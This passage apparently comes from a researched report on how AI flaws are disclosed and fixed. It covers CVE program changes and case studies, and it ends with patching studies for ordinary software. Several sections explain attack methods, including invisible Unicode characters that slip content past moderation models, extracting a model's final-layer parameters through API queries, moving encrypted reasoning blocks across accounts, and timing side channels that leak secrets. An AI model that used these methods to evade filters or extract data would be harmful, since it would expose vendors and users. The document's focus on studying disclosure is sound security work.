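These additions don't require a new catalogue. CISA added its own assessment to EchoLeak's entry within three days of publication, in a part of the record set aside for outside organisations, and somebody could add details about the model in the same way. "Doomed to fail" is therefore too pessimistic for flaws that break a security goal in an identifiable product. It is more accurate for weaknesses that nearly all models share, and for broken promises unrelated to security, where an independent panel would be new.

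### Changes in 2026

Most of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns models that find flaws in other software. More than 700 people registered for its forum in July, where participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and overworked open-source volunteers. They supported further work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes, according to the CVE Program (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* covers flaws that leading AI companies find in other people's products. In June, GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) introduced a label for records written with AI's help. The label doesn't indicate whether the flaw is in an AI product.

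One complaint at the forum does apply to flaws in AI. Companies struggle to tell which finished products contain a vulnerable component. A speaker from Red Hat recommended listing the precise source of each component in a product, and the same kind of list could identify an open-weight model inside an email assistant.

Changes aimed at AI flaws themselves were smaller. In April, MITRE revised how CWE-1427 relates to other weakness classes, according to Common Weakness Enumeration (2024). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, became a numbering authority for its own tools. SecurityBrief UK reports that a related foundation is starting to work on gaps in how CVE and the NVD handle agents.

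The most substantial work is happening outside CVE. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI chose the scheme by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. The scheme doesn't yet cover agents, and in early 2026 its designers began consulting another 20 experts about adding them. The standard could specify what a report should contain, but some organisation would still have to collect the reports, check them and decide who may read them.

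## What happened after AI flaws were reported or published

Researchers practise coordinated disclosure so that vendors can fix a flaw before attackers use it. The evidence on whether this works for AI is a small number of documented cases, most written up by the people who found the flaw. Larger studies exist only for ordinary software. In the AI cases, some vendors fixed the flaw within months, and others declined to fix it or never replied. Two companies dismissed a report in May 2026, then acted when another team sent them a stronger one.

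### The same trick in two industries

Unicode, the standard computers use to represent text, includes invisible characters, lookalike letters from different alphabets, and control characters that change the order in which text appears. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used these to mislead language models. If someone adds a few invisible characters to a hateful comment, it looks the same to a human reader, but the model that screens comments receives different input and may let it through.

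In the same year, Boucher and Anderson, two of the researchers, found that similar tricks worked on program code. The compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, would process a different program from the one a human reviewer saw. They called this flaw Trojan Source.

The researchers told four suppliers of large language systems about the first flaw and 19 suppliers of programming tools about the second. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, the researchers' own account, reports that most of the programming teams acted, though some needed prodding. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, adds that the disclosure lasted 99 days and led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. Of the language suppliers, only Google had done anything by the time the researchers gave a talk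 about it the following year, though Microsoft later began working on a fix. Piao and colleagues also describe the response as small and say that most of the model providers had not provided a fix at the time.

The comparison is unusually good because the same people reported related flaws in the same year. The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the difference: data scientists and C programmers may have different customs, large models take longer and cost more to rebuild and test, and the press was less interested in attacks on machine learning.

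The cost of rebuilding a model is the least convincing reason for not fixing this flaw. A supplier can use ordinary code to remove or convert the unusual characters before the text reaches the model, with no retraining. This step needs some care, because people who write in Arabic or Hebrew use some of the control characters legitimately, but it is much easier than teaching a model to ignore them.

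Still, four suppliers are too few to say much about an industry, and the disclosures also differed in other ways. *Talking Trojan* (2022) describes the part that bug bounty programmes and government disclosure assistance played in the Trojan Source case, so the programming teams may have been under more pressure to act.

### Extracting data and parameters from commercial models

In 2023 a team including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found that an unusual request could make ChatGPT print passages from its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. In early December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started flagging the request as a possible breach of OpenAI's terms. This filtered the request, but the model had still memorised the text, and a different request might have brought it out.

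Several of the same researchers then found a way to copy part of a commercial model through ordinary queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of the calculation, in which a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

z = W × g

Here g is a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far, W is a table of parameters, and z contains one score per token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. Because the model calculates each list of scores from only h numbers, at most h of the lists can be independent. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore count the independent ones to find h, which indicates the model's size, and can work out W up to a mathematical transformation.

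Companies didn't show customers the full list of scores, but some interfaces returned the few highest and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the whole list by changing these adjustments from query to query. Copying W cost less than $20 for each of two older OpenAI models, and the researchers estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

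The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular services that weren't, in case a variation of the attack worked on them. They got OpenAI's approval before copying the parameters of its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Others had found the flaw independently, so it might not have stayed secret for long.

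This is one of the most successful disclosures on record, but it may not be typical. The vendors had an obvious reason to protect the secret because it was their own, and they could protect it by restricting the interface without changing the model. Carlini's team also included staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher with no colleagues inside the company might have waited longer for an answer.

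A vendor can accept a report without fixing the flaw, so a bounty is good evidence that the report was valid but doesn't establish that the vendor's customers are any safer. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes an attack that weakens a model's safeguards by training it further on data that looks harmless. The researchers first told OpenAI about the attack on 17 January 2025, filed a formal report six days later and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and gave permission to publish. The researchers don't mention a fix by either company in their disclosure statement.

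### Fixes by some vendors and not others

In June 2025, the *Whisper Leak* researchers began notifying providers that the size and timing of encrypted messages could reveal private information. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, which rated the risk as moderate, in October. Microsoft's security response centre helped the researchers notify vendors, but several companies did not reply despite repeated reminders.

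If the researchers had published after 60 days, Mistral's and Microsoft's customers would have been exposed for weeks, though both companies might have worked faster with a shorter deadline. By November, waiting longer would probably have achieved little, because the remaining providers had either declined to fix the flaw or stayed silent.

Results were worse for the email agents in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. Their vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the paper was published, even though 16 had CVE identifiers. Counting acknowledgements or identifiers would therefore make this disclosure look much more successful than it was for the agents' users.

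EchoLeak, the prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ended better. Microsoft fixed the service and said it knew of no attacks on customers. The absence of attacks is less certain than the fix, because victims didn't have to click on anything and might not have noticed an attack to report.

### One weakness, reported twice

Vendors keep a model's intermediate reasoning secret, partly to stop competitors from training on it, but they send an encrypted copy to the customer's software. The software returns the copy with the next message, so the vendor does not have to store it.

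In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested what else a customer could do with these encrypted blocks. Green reports in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a block from one conversation in a different one, even under another customer's account. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared in a new conversation on a different account. But when Green told a model to keep a secret, it mostly did, even after he moved the block.

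Green also found that the amount of reasoning a model did could reveal a secret. He asked a model to do a long calculation if one bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the response took longer when the bit was 1. By repeating this for each bit, he could recover a short secret from an application's instructions.

Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and by the time Green sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might change its advice to developers. Green took these answers as permission to publish, and did so on 29 May. He called Anthropic's decision "fine" but advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations or accounts.

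Green's post inspired the stronger attack that Willison described, in which a weaker model writes out the reasoning of a better-protected one. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that the attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July. The main exception was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 11 days after Green's post. No other Claude model could read its reasoning blocks, but it is unclear whether this was related to the post.

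Panfilov and colleagues then looked for people whose secrets had been exposed. Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work, including encrypted blocks that the developers can't read. The researchers collected 6,708 such logs and decoded 315,320 blocks. About 5% of the logs leaked at least one sensitive item. Logs from genuine users, as opposed to test runs with invented people, contained 704 sensitive items, including 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords. Sixty-four of these items appeared only in the encrypted blocks, so a developer who removed every visible secret would still have published them. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

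Before publishing in August, Panfilov and colleagues reported the attacks to the model providers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Every model provider acknowledged the report, and the attacks stopped working. According to the researchers' account on the website of the security company Snyk, the fix mostly ties each block to the conversation and the model that produced it. Green had recommended something similar in May.

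The difference between the two responses is good evidence that a flaw can be harmful even if a vendor rejects the report. It is less clear why the vendors changed their minds. The August report had a working attack and real victims, and it came from a larger team. The underlying weakness was also public by then. OpenAI's first answer suggests that researchers should at least include the scripts in the original report.

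Green's post, published after the failed report, probably led to an earlier fix, since the second team built on it. But for about ten weeks, anyone else could have built on it too. Panfilov and colleagues write that many people came forward with similar techniques after their paper appeared. They don't describe any criminal use, but someone who decoded a stranger's public log would leave no trace on the stranger's computer. They therefore advise developers to assume that any secrets in logs they have already shared have been stolen.

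The fix also leaves part of the May report unresolved. Green pointed out that better encryption can't stop the length of the reasoning from revealing a secret.

### Publication without notice

Owiredu-Ashley published jailbreaks in March 2026 without telling the vendors, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not notify vendors before submitting their paper. Green and Rivasseau published after reports that, as far as they knew, had not led to a fix.

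None of these accounts describes an attacker using the published flaw. This is very weak evidence that publishing without notice is safe, because an account written before publication can't include later attacks. People who benefit from a jailbreak also have no reason to report it, and the vendor may not recognise the misuse in its logs.

Even with perfect records, four cases would be too few to show whether such publications lead to attacks. If one in ten led to a recorded attack, the chance of finding none in four would still be about 66% (0.9⁴). Owiredu-Ashley also limited the danger by offering the exact prompts only to researchers who asked for them, and Green had no reliable way to extract secrets from the blocks. The harm could be greater if somebody published a working prompt injection against a popular agent without first notifying its developer.

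### A patch that users may not have installed

Flowise is an open-source program that companies install on their own servers to build AI agents. It had a flaw of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run code on the server. The flaw was an ordinary software bug rather than a flaw in a model. The developers fixed it in version 3.0.6, released in September 2025.

In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck saw the first attempts to exploit the Flowise flaw. Münch, in *The Disclosure Vacuum Is a Remediation Vacuum in Disguise*, writes that between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations were still unpatched at the time, seven months after the fix, and uses this to argue that companies' failure to install patches is a bigger problem than poor disclosure.

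Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes a figure of 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations "on the public internet". The figure comes from a LinkedIn post by Caitlin Condon, who runs security research at VulnCheck. It counts every installation that VulnCheck could reach, whether or not its owner had installed the patch. SecurityWeek states that it is unclear how many were running a vulnerable version.

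The real number of vulnerable installations could be much smaller. If 30% of owners had not updated, for example, it would be between 3,600 and 4,500. The attacks were also limited at first, since all the activity VulnCheck had seen came from a single internet address. SecurityWeek reports attempts to exploit the flaw, which may not have succeeded.

Münch's broader argument is still plausible. Attackers had already used two other Flowise flaws and would have had little reason to try a third if every owner had updated. But Münch's company sells help fixing vulnerabilities, and the available figures don't show how many companies hadn't updated.

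Flowise is the clearest case here of outsiders trying to exploit a reported flaw, and its developers had already released a patch. Getting patches installed is a separate problem from notifying vendors, and it mostly affects AI software that customers run themselves. Microsoft avoided this problem with EchoLeak because it could fix Copilot on its own servers.

### Why the cases don't measure the effect of notice

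| Flaw | Who knew before publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters in text, 2021 | Four language-system suppliers | Google had acted by the next year, and Microsoft followed later |
| Training data from ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI, for 90 days | ChatGPT began to flag the request |
| Copying a model's last layer, 2024 | All services known to be vulnerable | OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces |
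| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft fixed the service |
| Size and timing of messages, 2025 | 28 providers | At least four deployed fixes |
| Email agents, 2025 | 67 vendors | 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws remained at publication |
| Moving encrypted reasoning, May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The underlying weakness remained in early July |
| Decoding encrypted reasoning, August 2026 | All affected providers | The attacks stopped working |
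| Jailbreaks using known framings, March 2026 | Nobody | No recorded response |
| Flowise, 2025 | The developers | Patch in September, attempted attacks by April |

The table is weak evidence that notifying vendors leads to fixes, even though the only flaw that nobody reported is also the only one with no recorded response. Owiredu-Ashley did not report the flaw because the techniques were already known, and vendors may have found them hard to remove even if notified. Researchers are also more likely to notify a vendor when the flaw is serious, the vendor is easy to identify and a fix looks possible, all of which make a fix more likely too.

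Suppose, with invented figures, that vendors fix 80% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones, whether or not they get advance notice. If researchers report 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones to vendors, vendors will fix 74 of those 100. If researchers publish 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones without notice, vendors will fix only 26. Notice would appear to almost triple the number of fixes, but the difference would come entirely from the mix of easy and hard flaws.

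The cases are also a selected sample, because researchers write up disclosures that led to a memorable result or that a conference requires them to describe. The record may omit vendors that quietly repaired a flaw after a private email, and researchers who gave up when their email went unanswered. There is no comparison group of similar flaws that researchers published immediately, so nobody can say how many of the fixes would have happened anyway.

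Judging by these cases, vendors can do something about at least some AI flaws, so reporting them is not always pointless. But vendors also sometimes ignore flaws they could fix, which means private notice is not enough on its own.

### Patching speed in ordinary software

Studies of ordinary software have much larger samples. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an early version of the team's work on patching, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. It found that publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch, which is consistent with the team's later estimate, and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

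Whether those 29 days are worth having depends on how much publication helps attackers. Let T be the number of days the vendor would take if the flaw stayed secret, a the daily harm while it is secret and b the daily harm once it is public. Secrecy then causes T × a of harm before the patch, and immediate publication causes (T − 29) × b. Publication is better only if

b / a < T / (T − 29)

If a vendor would otherwise take 90 days to fix a flaw, immediate publication does less harm than waiting only if it increases the daily harm by less than about 48%. If the vendor would take 60 days, the limit is about 94%. Attacks on some flaws have increased by several orders of magnitude after publication, so publishing those immediately would do more harm than waiting, but it could be worthwhile for a flaw that attackers ignore.

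This calculation compares immediate publication with complete secrecy. An embargo with a deadline is meant to get some of the extra speed while keeping the details private, but the 29 days don't measure how well a deadline alone works.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its analysis helped them. If so, that is a reason to send AI flaws through a coordinator. However, CERT/CC may also have tended to take on flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway.

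The same group studied attackers in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004). *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research* (Bai and Wu, 2023) summarizes the main result, which is that publication led to more frequent attacks that then declined over time. There is therefore evidence for both sides of the old dispute over full disclosure, because publicity made vendors act faster but also helped attackers.

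Bai and Wu traced the 100 most recent Linux vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers to their original reports. People had reported all 100 publicly before they were fixed, even though Linux has a private address for security reports. But an earlier study of two Apache programs found that developers fixed most vulnerabilities before the public learned of them, so the practice varies between projects.

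The finding is probably less serious than it sounds. Linux developers normally post proposed patches to a public mailing list for review, so some of these public reports may have included the fix. An attacker who reads the list could still exploit the flaw before the patch reaches users, but that is a different danger from a published flaw with no fix.

Bai and Wu also measured the time between the first email and the accepted fix for 1,818 memory bugs, a type that is often dangerous. About 8% took more than a month. The shares they give for delays under and over one day add to 110%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The study includes only bugs that developers eventually fixed, which makes the process look faster than it was. It also has no privately reported bugs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether private reporting would have been faster or slower.

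In a larger set of 37,971 fixes, reports from universities had a typical delay of 3.65 days, compared with 2.72 for reports from companies. Bai and Wu found that students often made simple mistakes, such as forgetting to copy in the main mailing list. Long reports also took longer, partly because they often covered several bugs. Academic AI researchers could avoid some of this delay by sending a short report on each flaw to the right address.

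Outside researchers who report a jailbreak in a hosted model should not expect a fix within three days, because they can't send the vendor a corrected model. A report of a Linux flaw can include the corrected code, so the maintainer only has to check it.
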